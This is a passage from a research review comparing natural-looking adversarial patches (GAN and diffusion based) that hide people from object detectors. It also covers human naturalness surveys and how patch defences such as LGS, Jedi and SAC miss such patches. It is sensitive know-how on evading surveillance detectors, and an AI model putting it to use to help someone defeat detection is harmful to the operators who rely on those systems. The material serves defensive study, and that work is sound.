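The GAN patch transferred better within the YOLO family, scoring 20 to 46 points below grey on the four other YOLO detectors. Training on more YOLO detectors did not help against Faster R-CNN, where a patch trained on three of them at once scored 61.28. But patches trained on Faster R-CNN did work on YOLO detectors. One reduced YOLOv4-tiny to 29.06, which is 35.68 points below grey, but reduced Faster R-CNN itself only to 42.47, which is 19.07 below grey. Faster R-CNN therefore seems harder to fool in general, in addition to differing from the YOLO models.

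How strong a transferred patch appears depends on which control patch it is compared with. On Faster R-CNN, a random-noise patch scored 73.00 and a white one 65.40. The transferred GAN patch has a 13-point lead over the noise patch but almost none over a grey one. The strongest plain patch is the most useful baseline because an attacker can use it without any optimisation.

Camouflage patterns from UPC, an earlier method for making natural-looking attacks, scored 61.87 on Faster R-CNN, the detector they were trained on. This was slightly worse than the grey square. Covering alone also caused nearly half of the damage done by Pavlitskaya and colleagues' conventional patch.

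### Diffusion models in place of GANs

Hu and colleagues expected better generators to produce more realistic patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* tried this with Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from text descriptions. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, developers mix a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. At $a_t=0.5$, the image and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. The network receives the noisy image and estimates the noise in it, written $\hat\epsilon$. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

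$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeats this estimate at lower and lower noise levels, with a text description guiding each step. Training does not use a discriminator. Stable Diffusion applies these steps to a compressed version of the image, which saves computation.

The attack begins with an ordinary generated picture, for example of a Pomeranian. In each round, it adds noise to the current patch and uses the model to remove it, guided by the same description. It then pastes the denoised patch onto people in the training photographs and computes the same detection loss as the GAN method. The gradient passes back through the denoising steps and changes the patch slightly before the next round.

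Redrawing helps preserve the natural look because the model tends to replace details that do not fit the description. The amount of noise determines how much it replaces, and so controls the trade-off between attack strength and natural appearance. With very little noise, the method behaves much like a GAN latent search and image quality suffers, but if the noise is heavy, the model produces an attractive image on which the attack has little influence.

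The AP scores below are for patches trained and tested on the same detector. The last column is the share of 114 survey participants who judged the diffusion patch more natural than the GAN patch made for that detector.

| Detector | GAN patch | Diffusion patch | Conventional patch trained on YOLOv2 | Preferred the diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 11.62 | 2.68 | 85.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 28.53 | 22.51 | 92.1% |
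| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 8.31 | 8.74 | 64.0% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 14.47 | 12.89 | 93.0% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 8.45 | 3.25 | 86.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | 37.81 | 39.41 | 64.0% |

The diffusion patches were both stronger and more natural than the GAN patches on every detector. At least part of the GAN patches' weakness therefore came from the generator or the search, because a trade-off fixed by the nature of detectors would not allow improvement in both strength and naturalness. In a separate question, 69.29 percent of participants called a diffusion patch natural, compared with 14.03 percent for a GAN patch and 2.63 percent for the conventional one. These percentages correspond to 79, 16 and 3 people, so each seems to be based on a single picture.

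The improvement in strength was less impressive than the improvement in looks. It was less than half a point on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny. On YOLOv3, the diffusion patch scored 28.53, almost the same as the 28.81 of the GAN patch trained on YOLOv3-tiny. A better search with the old generator might have given the same result. The conventional patch was trained only on YOLOv2, and its lead over natural patches on that detector shrank just from 9.38 to 8.94 points.

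The diffusion patches did not transfer better either. Across nine detectors, the diffusion patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny gave an average AP of 38.35, compared with 36.99 for the GAN patch trained on the same detector. On the full-size YOLOv4, the diffusion patch was less effective than an unoptimised picture, with an AP of 68.89 compared with 63.55. A diffusion patch trained on all nine detectors averaged 32.35, while the conventional patch, trained on YOLOv2 alone, averaged 19.86. This 12.5-point gap is the clearest sign in the study that a natural appearance still weakens the attack, because the natural patch had every advantage in training.

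In one of the study's smaller experiments, however, giving up naturalness barely strengthened the attack. When the search continued without the text description, the patch lost its natural look, but its AP on YOLOv4-tiny was 8.21 instead of 8.45. A natural-looking car patch made with a description reached a lower AP of 7.75. Giving up naturalness helps only if the search finds the stronger patterns that the extra freedom allows, and here it apparently did not.

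Diffusion models also allow other search strategies. *A Guided Diffusion-based Approach to Natural Adversarial Patch Generation* (He, She and colleagues, 2024) uses a predictor that estimates a patch's success rate from the detector's output. The predictor's gradient steers the model as it generates the patch, in the same way that a text description does. The paper reports patches that look more natural than those from earlier methods and are still highly effective.

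### Attempts to narrow the gap since 2024

*Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers good evidence that an inadequate search can exaggerate the trade-off. Its patches are meant to blend into a particular place, so they do not depict objects. The method groups the colours in a photograph of the place into a small palette, and every pixel must use one of them. A conventional patch with no colour limit then serves as a "teacher". The optimiser adjusts the restricted patch so that the detector's internal features resemble those the teacher produces, especially in regions where the two patches lead to different detection scores.

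The AP scores below are for YOLOv2, on which the restricted patches were trained, and for three other detectors: YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | Average of the three others |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 68.46 | 81.55 |
| GAN patch | 28.15 | 53.87 |
| Restricted colours, no teacher | 28.85 | 62.23 |
| Restricted colours, with teacher | 21.46 | 51.27 |

Both restricted patches had to use colours from the surroundings, so the improvement from the teacher did not depend on relaxing that limit. The teacher lowered AP by 7.39 points on YOLOv2 and by 10.96 on the other detectors. Without it, the search had evidently missed much stronger patches in the same range of colours. In the gap equation, the teacher reduced $e_{\mathcal N}$ and did not change the inherent part.

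The grey, white and random patches are good controls, but the results table leaves out the teacher, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. The comparison with the GAN patch is also doubtful. The researchers used a ready-made patch that scored 28.15 on YOLOv2 (lower is stronger), while Hu and colleagues reached 12.06 with one trained on YOLOv2. The ready-made patch may have been trained on another detector, although the two tests also differ in other ways, such as image size. On Faster R-CNN, the GAN patch was slightly stronger than the distilled one, at 64.30 against 67.12.

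*DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that natural-looking patches from GANs and diffusion models often fail to balance stealth with attack strength, and give users little control over the design. Its method uses a diffusion model to make patches that users can customise. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2025) presents the same method under a new name. However, fixing the design in advance narrows the search, so a customised patch can at best be as strong as the strongest natural-looking patch of any design.

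Yan and colleagues try to reduce the inherent part of the gap by searching a larger set of natural pictures. They argue that earlier methods search too narrowly because they fix the subject in advance, usually as a dog. Their method, Diff-NAT, starts with the description "A high quality image of a dog" but lets the last word change. A diffusion model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the attack shifts the numbers for "dog" to weaken detection, which may turn the picture into another animal. The method alternates between adjusting the word and adjusting the latent code, which changes details such as pose but not the subject.

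This reduced YOLOv2's AP to 4.37, compared with 9.70 for the best earlier natural-looking method. The inequality would suggest such a gain, since a search over many subjects includes everything a search over dogs can find. Hu and colleagues measured an AP of 2.13 for a conventional patch on YOLOv2, which is not much lower, though the two tests may not be comparable. Yan and colleagues compared their method with seven other attacks, none of which is a conventional patch, so their comparison measures progress among natural-looking patches and not the remaining gap with conventional ones. Their best results for strength and appearance also come from different patches. The patch with the AP of 4.37 was made for YOLOv2, while the patch that 34 of 45 participants picked as one of the four most natural was made for YOLOv3.

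Work that puts attack strength first still sacrifices appearance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) simultaneously attacks a detector's confidence, the position of its boxes and the step that removes duplicate boxes. The method uses a loss that suppresses noise and blends the patch with the texture of clothing, but the paper lists the patch's limited naturalness as a weakness and suggests disguising it as a common pattern in future work.

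### Covering more of the body

The strongest apparent counterexample comes from the rendered tests of tile camouflage by Wang and colleagues. These are success rates against YOLOv5, in percent.

| Pattern | Single patch | Whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage, not optimised | n/a | 12.8 |
| Conventional patch of Thys and colleagues | 12.6 | 62.1 |
| GAN patch | 37.7 | 66.7 |
| AdvReal, a recent patch attack | 72.5 | 97.2 |
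| Tile camouflage | n/a | 97.5 |

Here the GAN patch is three times as successful as the conventional one. But the conventional patch did no better than random camouflage, so its pattern had no measurable effect in this test. At three metres it succeeded only 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for random camouflage. In the flat pasted images of *Diffusion to Confusion*, the same kind of patch was slightly stronger than the GAN patch against a small version of YOLOv5, lowering AP to 34.00 compared with 38.19. The ranking probably reversed because the old patch works poorly against a new detector and on rendered clothing. The more recent AdvReal patch was almost twice as successful as the GAN patch.

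When both covered the whole outfit, tile camouflage scored 97.5 percent and AdvReal scored 97.2 percent. These scores are too close to the maximum to show which is stronger, though a harder test might separate them. AdvCaT, an earlier natural-looking camouflage, scored only 73.6 percent on the same clothing, so camouflage can evidently be much more effective than that result suggested while keeping its general appearance.

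A larger area can partly make up for the attack strength lost by making a patch look natural, as it did when the GAN patch covered the whole outfit. An attacker who wants a small natural-looking patch cannot compensate this way, and at equal size AdvReal led the GAN patch by 34.8 points.

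## What people notice when they look at these patches

An attacker who accepts a weaker patch because it looks natural benefits only if its appearance affects how people react. Most surveys test this by showing people the patch without a surrounding scene and asking whether it looks natural. Three research groups have run such surveys on the GAN patches of Hu and colleagues.

| Survey | People | Conventional patches | GAN patches | Real picture |
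|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, first survey | 24 | 8.3% and 50.0% | 66.7% and 75.0% | n/a |
| Hu and colleagues, second survey | 24 | n/a | 62.5% | 100% |
| *Diffusion to Confusion* | 114 | 2.63% | 14.03% | 99.99% |
| Lapid and colleagues | 40 | 14.6 out of 100 | 59.6 out of 100 | n/a |

The table gives the percentage of participants who called each example natural, for the examples Hu and colleagues chose to print. Their first survey mixed three of their own patches with 12 conventional ones, and their second mixed six of their patches with six real images. In the first survey, two of the 24 participants voted for a patch by Thys and colleagues, but 12 voted for a conventional patch from another team. The more popular GAN patch got 18 votes, only six more. In the second survey, everyone voted for a real photograph of a dog, and 15 people voted for the GAN patch.

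The GAN patch did far worse in *Diffusion to Confusion*. It may simply have been a less convincing picture. The participants had also seen examples of what the researchers meant by "naturalistic" before they voted, and they judged the GAN patch alongside real images and sharper pictures from a diffusion model. Most of the competition in Hu and colleagues' first survey was conventional. (The 99.99 percent for the real image must mean everyone, since one dissenter among 114 would have lowered it to 99.1.)

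Lapid and colleagues asked 40 people to rate how natural patches looked from 1 to 7, defining a natural image as one that looks like an authentic view of the real world. They showed three patches from each of three methods and converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. One GAN patch by Hu and colleagues scored 100 and another scored 25, while a conventional patch scored 0. The conversion probably set the best of the nine patches to 100 and the worst to 0, because otherwise all 40 people would have to have given the first patch the top rating and the last one the bottom rating.

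Lapid and colleagues' patches averaged 72.3, which is 12.7 points above those of Hu and colleagues. But each method had only three patches, and the scores within one method spanned 75 points, so the difference is not evidence that the black-box method makes more natural pictures. Across the surveys, people found GAN patches more natural than most conventional ones, but how many people call a given GAN patch natural depends heavily on the picture and on what they see beside it.

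### Telling generated eyeglasses from real ones

Sharif and colleagues said they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglasses, and asked 301 online participants to label pairs of glasses as real or generated. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 adversarial ones, all on the same frame shape.

Participants labelled 61 percent of the real designs and 47 percent of the GAN-made frames as real. Their overall accuracy was about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the fake frames came from the team's earlier digital attack, which optimised pixels directly, participants labelled 31 percent of them as real and were about 65 percent accurate overall. They also mistook 39 percent of the real designs for fakes, probably because the pictures were flat and not photorealistic.

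These averages understate the problem for a defender, because an attacker needs only one convincing pair of frames and can choose which to use. Participants labelled the most convincing 26 percent of the digital GAN-made frames as real more than 60 percent of the time, as often as the better half of the real designs. Among frames made to be printed and worn, 14 percent reached that level.

Frames meant to work for many different wearers looked less realistic. Participants labelled them as real 38 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for frames made for a particular wearer.

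The participants knew that some of the designs were generated, so they were more alert than a passer-by would be. But they never saw the glasses on a face, and nobody asked them to look for an attack.

### Ratings of patterns in a scene

Li and colleagues collected ratings of whole scenes for their dataset, Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN). They used a driving simulator to render a car with seven kinds of surface: five adversarial patterns, a harmless painting and the ordinary finish. None of the five was a GAN patch. They varied the background, light, distance and viewing angle, which gave 2,688 images.

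The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After the screen went dark, they rated the image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The ordinary car averaged 3.93 and the most natural attack averaged 2.77, even though three of the five methods base their pattern on an ordinary picture.

*Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states that raters were told to judge whether the picture was "natural and beautiful". An ugly paint job can still look natural, so some of the low ratings may reflect dislike rather than suspicion.

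The raters also disagreed a good deal. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters agree and near 0 when their ratings have nothing in common, was 0.22, and rose to 0.34 after Li and colleagues removed the least consistent ratings. If that figure describes single raters, the average of ten of them has a reliability of

$$\frac{10\times 0.34}{1+9\times 0.34}\approx 0.84$$

Averages over ten or more people are thus fairly dependable, but a guard at a door is one person.

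Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and choosing the best viewing conditions raised naturalness by up to 34.73 percent. Viewing conditions also changed how the attacks ranked. A pattern from the method UPC was more natural overall than one from AdvCam, but AdvCam's could look more natural at ten metres. A survey that shows every patch from a single viewpoint can therefore give the wrong ranking.

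Participants gave lower ratings to images where their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. The odd pattern may have attracted their gaze, or looking longer may have made them more critical, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. One of the attacks, DAS, was designed to escape human attention, but participants' gaze patterns were no different for it than for the other attacks.

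The picture behind the pattern mattered too. Three of the attacks were rated 5 to 8 percent higher when a cat replaced the pictures originally chosen for them. To find out why, Li and colleagues asked 28 more people to compare ten pictures in pairs. Half chose the picture that looked more natural by itself, and favoured a flower, a bird and a cat. The other half chose the one that would look more natural on a car, and favoured a cat, a dog and the cartoon character Pikachu. How natural people find a picture by itself thus doesn't predict how well it suits its setting. However, each group had only 14 people, and the second group only imagined the pictures on a car.

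Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, put the GAN patch of Hu and colleagues into a scene. They covered simulated vehicles with it and with patterns from other attacks, and 20 volunteers rated the results on a scale up to 10. The GAN pattern averaged 5.37. A pattern that simply matched the background, with no attack in it, averaged 6.35, and the least natural attack averaged 1.65. This was a hard test for the GAN patch, which Hu and colleagues made for the front of a shirt. When volunteers rated it again among a different selection of attacks, it averaged only 3.50, which further suggests that such ratings depend on the other patterns shown.

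### Automatic naturalness scores

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers would like a program to predict the ratings. Li and colleagues measured how well programs do this with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_n d_n^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $d_n$ is the difference between an image's rank according to people and its rank according to the program. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. If people rank five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a program ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

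The table gives the correlations for the simulated scenes and for 504 photographs of a toy car with printed patterns stuck to it.

| Score | Simulated scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 trained on PAN | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| HyperIQA trained on PAN | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA trained on PAN | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM compares the structure of an image with that of a reference image and is not trained on the ratings. The others are neural networks. Li and colleagues designed one of them, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA). It estimates the probability $p_\ell$ that a person would give each rating $\ell$ from 1 to 5, and predicts the average $\sum_\ell \ell\,p_\ell$. It is trained to match the spread of the human ratings and to rely on the parts of the image that people looked at.

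Most of the improvement came from training on the ratings, not from the network's design. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reached a correlation of only 0.11 when trained on another collection of images but 0.69 when trained on PAN. DPA added 0.06 to that. All the networks did much worse on the photographs, and DPA's correlation fell to 0.55 on simulated scenes when the type of attack being tested was left out of its training. A new type of attack photographed in the street would combine both difficulties.

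An attacker can also optimise a pattern to raise such a score. Li and colleagues added DPA's prediction to the objective of DAS and asked 11 new people to rate the results. At one setting, naturalness rose by 18.93 percent and the attack became slightly stronger.

Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate naturalness. With a plain request for a score, its average ratings for seven patterns had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with those of the 20 volunteers. The correlation rose to 0.93 when the prompt included two example images with scores and told the model to find and describe the object before rating it. This is much higher than DPA's result, but it is based on seven averages, while DPA was tested on ranking about 270 individual images.

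In their main comparison, GPT-4o also gave an unaltered vehicle 5.23, a background-matched one 5.60 and the researchers' own adversarial pattern 5.86. The score evidently increases when a vehicle blends in better. An ordinary car isn't suspicious just because it doesn't match the road, so a high score doesn't mean that a pattern is less suspicious than no pattern.

### Noticing a patch is a different task

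Attack papers often assume that a patch that looks natural will go unnoticed. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), for example, expects people to tell the wearer of an unnatural patch that the T-shirt looks strange, and presents logos and cartoon characters as a way to avoid this. That is plausible, but naturalness votes don't measure how people react when they see the shirt.

Few researchers have tested claims of this sort. Li and colleagues surveyed 48 physical attacks, 20 of which were claimed to be natural or stealthy. Eleven of those claims had no experiment behind them, and five were tested with people. Participants in these five tests judged naturalness or said what an object was, but none were asked to find an attack. The survey missed at least one relevant study, because it lists the adversarial eyeglasses as having no evaluation of naturalness, but participants in that study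 were not asked to find an attack either.

Bai and colleagues ran an online survey in which people marked the photographs where they noticed a synthetic patch. *IAP* (2025) used a similar task to test patches made to be nearly invisible. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. They saw each attacked image next to the clean original and could say that either one, both or neither was adversarial. They identified 94.5 percent of the images from a conventional patch attack and 4.2 percent of those from the new method. An inspector would have a harder task, without the clean original for comparison. But these were digital images, and an attack that has to survive printing and filming needs larger, more visible changes.

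In both studies, people knew there was something to find, as a guard told to look for patches would. None of these studies measured how often an unsuspecting passer-by notices a natural-looking patch. The 2.5-second limit in the PAN study, which also used an eye tracker, resembles a quick glance, but the participants knew they had to rate every image, and the car was the obvious thing to look at.

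In a general study of visual search, *Target Features Affect Visual Search, A Study of Eye Fixations*, Samiei and Clark (2022) found that people locate larger targets faster and with fewer fixations. An attacker who enlarges a natural-looking patch to regain attack strength therefore probably makes it easier for a guard to find. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) reports that people also find it hard to tell when they have looked at an image long enough, so they may stop too early or spend a long time searching an image that contains no target. Both findings concern people who know what they are looking for. A guard who has learned to look for garish noise may see a dog on a shirt and not recognize it as a patch.

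In the eye-tracking study *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (De Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025), 255 people chose under time pressure which of two pictures was real and which was AI-generated. This experiment could be adapted to patches by showing participants street scenes or camera footage, most of it without a patch, and telling only some of them what to look for. It would also need ordinary printed shirts as a control, because people may notice a picture of a dog on a shirt without suspecting anything.

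### Inspecting signs, posters and camera footage

Traffic signs are the easiest to check because their correct appearance is known. An inspector can compare a sign with the official design and remove anything extra, without deciding whether a scrawl is vandalism or an attack. An inspector who has the approved artwork can check a roadside poster the same way, but the comparison has to be careful, since Kong and colleagues misled a steering model with a poster almost identical to the original advertisement.

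Clothing and objects that people carry have no official design. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that papers, phones, tablets and posters all blend into everyday surroundings and can carry a patch. A patch can even be an unaltered photograph, which people cannot recognize as an attack by looking at it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested this on an image classifier by pasting unaltered natural images into other pictures. Of 50,000 such images, 3,451 (6.9 percent) produced a chosen wrong label at least half the time. However, the classifier already tended to confuse those wrong labels with the right ones, and hiding a person from a detector is a different task.

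A guard at the entrance may not see the patch, because some clothing hides it until the wearer is ready to use it. The garments in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) hide their patches until the wearer heats them, after which they appear within 50 seconds.

Someone reviewing camera footage can check the detector's output rather than the look of the clothes. In the test scenes with the heated clothing, the detector misses the wearer and draws boxes around the people nearby. If the video shows these boxes, the reviewer can look for a person in plain view who doesn't have one. The wearer's box may also flicker. With Hu and colleagues' dog shirt, the detector missed the wearer in most frames but not all.

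A missing box is only a reason to look closer, because detectors also miss people for ordinary reasons, such as distance from the camera. The reviewer can cover the printed picture with a grey square in the recorded image and run the detector again. If the box comes back, the picture probably caused the miss. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest this would often work, since grey squares on people's clothing impaired detection far less than the dog patch did.

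Checking footage this way takes time, and operators use detectors so that nobody has to watch all of it. A faster first step is to compare the number of people detected with a count that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a turnstile count, and to review the video only where the two disagree.

### The cost of suspecting every printed shirt

The alternative is to treat any large picture on clothing as a possible attack. Suppose 20,000 of a site's 100,000 visitors wear a shirt with a large print, and ten of those prints are adversarial. Stopping everyone with a large print would mean 2,000 stops for each adversarial patch.

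Letting guards use their judgement would help only a little. If they recognised adversarial shirts as well as Sharif and colleagues' participants recognised adversarial eyeglasses, they would stop 53 percent of the attackers and 39 percent of the people with ordinary prints. That is about five of the ten attackers and 7,800 other visitors, or roughly 1,500 stops for each patch found. Real guards might do better or worse, but when attacks are this rare, even a small rate of false alarms means stopping far more innocent people than attackers.

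A guard who stops someone also learns little without testing the shirt in front of the site's own detector. Even if the print hides its wearer from that detector, the guard still won't know why the person is wearing it. Hu and colleagues present their patches partly as protection against people who use automated vision to collect personal information, and some wearers may want only that protection.

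## Why automated patch detectors miss natural-looking patches

When guards can't inspect every printed shirt, operators can add a patch detector, which searches each image for patches before the object detector processes it. It usually paints over whatever it finds, so a patch that it catches does little more harm than a plain square. A patch that looks like a picture of a dog can evade two kinds of patch detector. One kind measures a property that its designers noticed in conventional patches, such as abrupt changes of colour. The other is a neural network trained on example patches.

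### Sharp edges and high entropy

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, based their defence, known as LGS, on the strong contrast between neighbouring pixels in conventional patches. At each pixel, LGS calculates

$$\|\nabla x\|=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\Big)^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions. This gradient measures how quickly the picture itself changes, and has nothing to do with the gradients an attacker uses to optimise a patch. LGS rescales the values so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and ignores every block whose average is 0.1 or less. In the remaining blocks, it multiplies each pixel by $1-\lambda g$, where $g$ is the rescaled gradient. With $\lambda=2.3$, a pixel with a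 gradient of 0.3 keeps 31 percent of its brightness, and one above about 0.43 turns black.

LGS worked well on the patches it was designed for. Noise patches covering about 2 percent of each ImageNet photograph reduced the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 from 75.61 to 11.00 percent, and LGS restored it to 70.90 percent. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that LGS was the most resistant of the compared defences to an attack designed to get past such image filters. But Naseer and colleagues tested LGS only on noise patches that attacked a classifier, and those attacks did not reward smoothness.

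Attackers usually optimise patches for object detectors with a total variation penalty, which reduces the same differences between neighbouring pixels that LGS measures. A generated dog can also have an evenly coloured coat and a blurred background, which keep those differences small. If the blocks on the dog have an average gradient of 0.08 and those on a nearby fence have an average of 0.2, LGS darkens the fence and leaves the dog unchanged.

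Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy instead. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness $k$, the entropy of the window is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

A window of uniform brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has 8 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues cut 50-by-50-pixel pieces from ordinary photographs and adversarial patches, and found that the pieces from patches had at least about 30 percent higher entropy on average. They also tracked a conventional patch during optimisation. It started as a uniform image, but its entropy soon passed the average for natural images and ended close to that of random noise.

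The Jedi defence marks image windows whose entropy is well above the average for clean images. A small network then completes the outline of the suspected patch, and Jedi fills the area with colours from its surroundings.

Entropy depends on which brightness values occur, not on how they are arranged, so it is a different cue from sharp edges. A smooth ramp from black to white can reach the maximum of 8 bits with hardly any edges, while a black-and-white checkerboard has the sharpest possible edges and an entropy of only 1 bit. Jedi could therefore detect a softly shaded patch of a dog that LGS misses. But ordinary photographs also contain soft shading, and Tarchoun and colleagues found some overlap between the entropies of patches and photographs. Jedi has little to detect in a patch whose entropy is no higher than that of a tree or a crowd.

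The evidence on Jedi and GAN patches is contradictory. Tarchoun and colleagues report that entropy stays high in natural-looking patches and that Jedi undid up to 76 percent of successful attacks that used Hu and colleagues' patches. But when they compared how accurately each defence locates patches, Jedi found only 38.80 percent of the GAN patches, compared with 87 to 93 percent of patches in the other three tests. LGS found 73.11 percent of the GAN patches, more than in any of its other tests. According to the description of the experiments, the patches on these photographs were Thys and colleagues' conventional ones, so the GAN label may be a mistake. Until that is settled, the result can't be used to judge which cue works better on natural-looking patches.

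### Unusual activity inside the detector

Adversarial patch-feature energy (APE) examines a neural network's internal features instead of the pixels. It looks for regions with unusual energy, which roughly means unusually strong responses. A generated image of a dog contains fur, eyes and grass, all of which appear in the photographs used to train object detectors. Its features may therefore stay within the ordinary range even though their combination lowers the score for "person".

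An attack doesn't necessarily depend on the internal signal that reveals it. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) used the Grad-CAM score as that signal. This score measures the evidence for a class, and PS-GAN uses it to place its patches. Conventional patches that hid people had unusually high scores for "person", although one would expect low ones. Painting the highest-scoring 15 percent of pixels grey let YOLO detect 46 of 50 hidden people. Liang and colleagues then adjusted the patches to reduce these scores by about 70 percent while preserving the attack, and 28 of the 50 got past the defence.

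Those adjusted patches were still conventional, and the researchers lowered their scores deliberately. But the experiment shows that a patch can lose a telltale property and still work. A generator could have the same effect unintentionally, because it restricts the patch to ordinary textures.

### Resemblance to known patches

A patch detector can also learn from examples. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a network to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch. *PatchZero* (2023) describes a similar method that repaints the marked pixels with an average colour. Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to a YOLO detector, so the same network draws boxes around people and patches.

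These networks learn whatever separates the patches in their training images from the background. *PatchZero* describes adversarial patches as "highly textured and different in appearance from natural images". If all the training patches fit that description, a network can detect them by their garish texture alone, and training does not push it to learn anything subtler. The training backgrounds also contain animals, flowers and printed clothes, all marked as harmless, so a dog patch may resemble the background examples more than the patch examples.

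### A direct comparison

In *NAPGuard* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested five of these methods on a new collection of 9,266 images with 25 different patches. Fifteen of the patches were natural-looking, including nine GAN patches made with the method of Hu and colleagues (GNAP). The table gives AP for finding the patch, so a higher score here is better for the defender. AdvPatch, the conventional patch of Thys and colleagues, is one of the five types in the first column of numbers. LAP is another kind of natural-looking patch that uses cartoon pictures.

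| Patch detector | Average of five conventional types | AdvPatch | GNAP | Diffusion patch | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 9.48 | 8.33 | 4.09 | 6.38 | 4.39 |
| APE | 19.46 | 4.27 | 12.09 | 9.34 | 7.28 |
| SAC | 13.11 | 5.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PatchZero | 3.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ad-YOLO | 53.14 | 47.69 | 34.04 | 40.51 | 17.74 |

All five detectors did worse on natural-looking patches on average. But four of them also did badly on most conventional patches, so their low scores on GNAP are weak evidence that a natural appearance makes patches harder to detect. PatchZero scored zero on both AdvPatch and GNAP, and APE found GNAP patches more accurately than AdvPatch ones. Only Ad-YOLO detected conventional patches well enough for a useful comparison. It averaged 53.14 on conventional patches and 30.76 on natural-looking ones, but its scores on conventional patches ranged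 from 94.79 on one type to 10.29 on another.

Differences in training account for part of the gap between Ad-YOLO and the others. Wu and colleagues trained Ad-YOLO on their own collection of images but did not retrain SAC and PatchZero on it, because those methods need every patch pixel marked and the collection has only boxes. An ordinary YOLOv5 network trained on the collection to find only patches scored 68.00 on GNAP, so a neural network can learn to detect at least some of these GAN patches.

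The measure also suits some methods better than others. LGS, APE, SAC and PatchZero produce pixel masks, which Wu and colleagues converted into boxes. If a box lies inside the patch but covers only 40 percent of it, the overlap is 0.4, below the required 0.5, so the patch counts as missed. Painting over that 40 percent might still have stopped the attack.

False alarms also lower AP. If LGS found every patch but also marked nine other places per image, all ranked above the patch, only about one box in ten would be correct and AP would be about 10. Wu and colleagues found that LGS and APE marked many regions that contained no patch.

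A low patch-detection score is therefore weak evidence that a defence fails to stop patches from hiding people. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, object detectors averaged an AP of 71.58 for people with LGS, the fourth-best result among nine defences. They averaged 60.88 with SAC, which Wu and colleagues also found nearly useless. Zheng and colleagues had changed LGS to paint over the marked regions, because they considered smoothing insufficient against patches that are already smooth.

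### Conflicting results for SAC

*Diffusion to Confusion*, the study that replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, seems to contradict SAC's score of zero on GNAP. According to its appendix, published on the SigPort repository, SAC detects and removes the GAN patches of Hu and colleagues, so that YOLOv2 finds the pedestrians again. The paper bases this claim on example images.

The figures in the main paper largely resolve the conflict. They give YOLOv2's AP for detecting people, with and without SAC.

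| Patch | Without SAC | With SAC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.68 | 24.53 | 21.85 |
| GAN | 12.06 | 16.32 | 4.26 |
| Diffusion | 11.62 | 11.62 | 0.00 |

SAC evidently removed only a few GAN patches. Hu and colleagues measured an AP of 72.66 on YOLOv2 with a plain grey square, roughly the score to expect if SAC painted over every patch. Relative to that score, SAC achieved about 7 percent of the possible gain in AP for the GAN patch and 31 percent for the conventional one. The example images in the appendix could be genuine but unrepresentative.

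The remaining difference may come from how each study measured success. SAC can remove enough of a patch to reveal a person without marking the patch accurately enough to count in Wu and colleagues' test. The patches also differed. *Diffusion to Confusion* used one GAN patch trained against YOLOv2, while Wu and colleagues used nine.

### Harder to detect but less harmful

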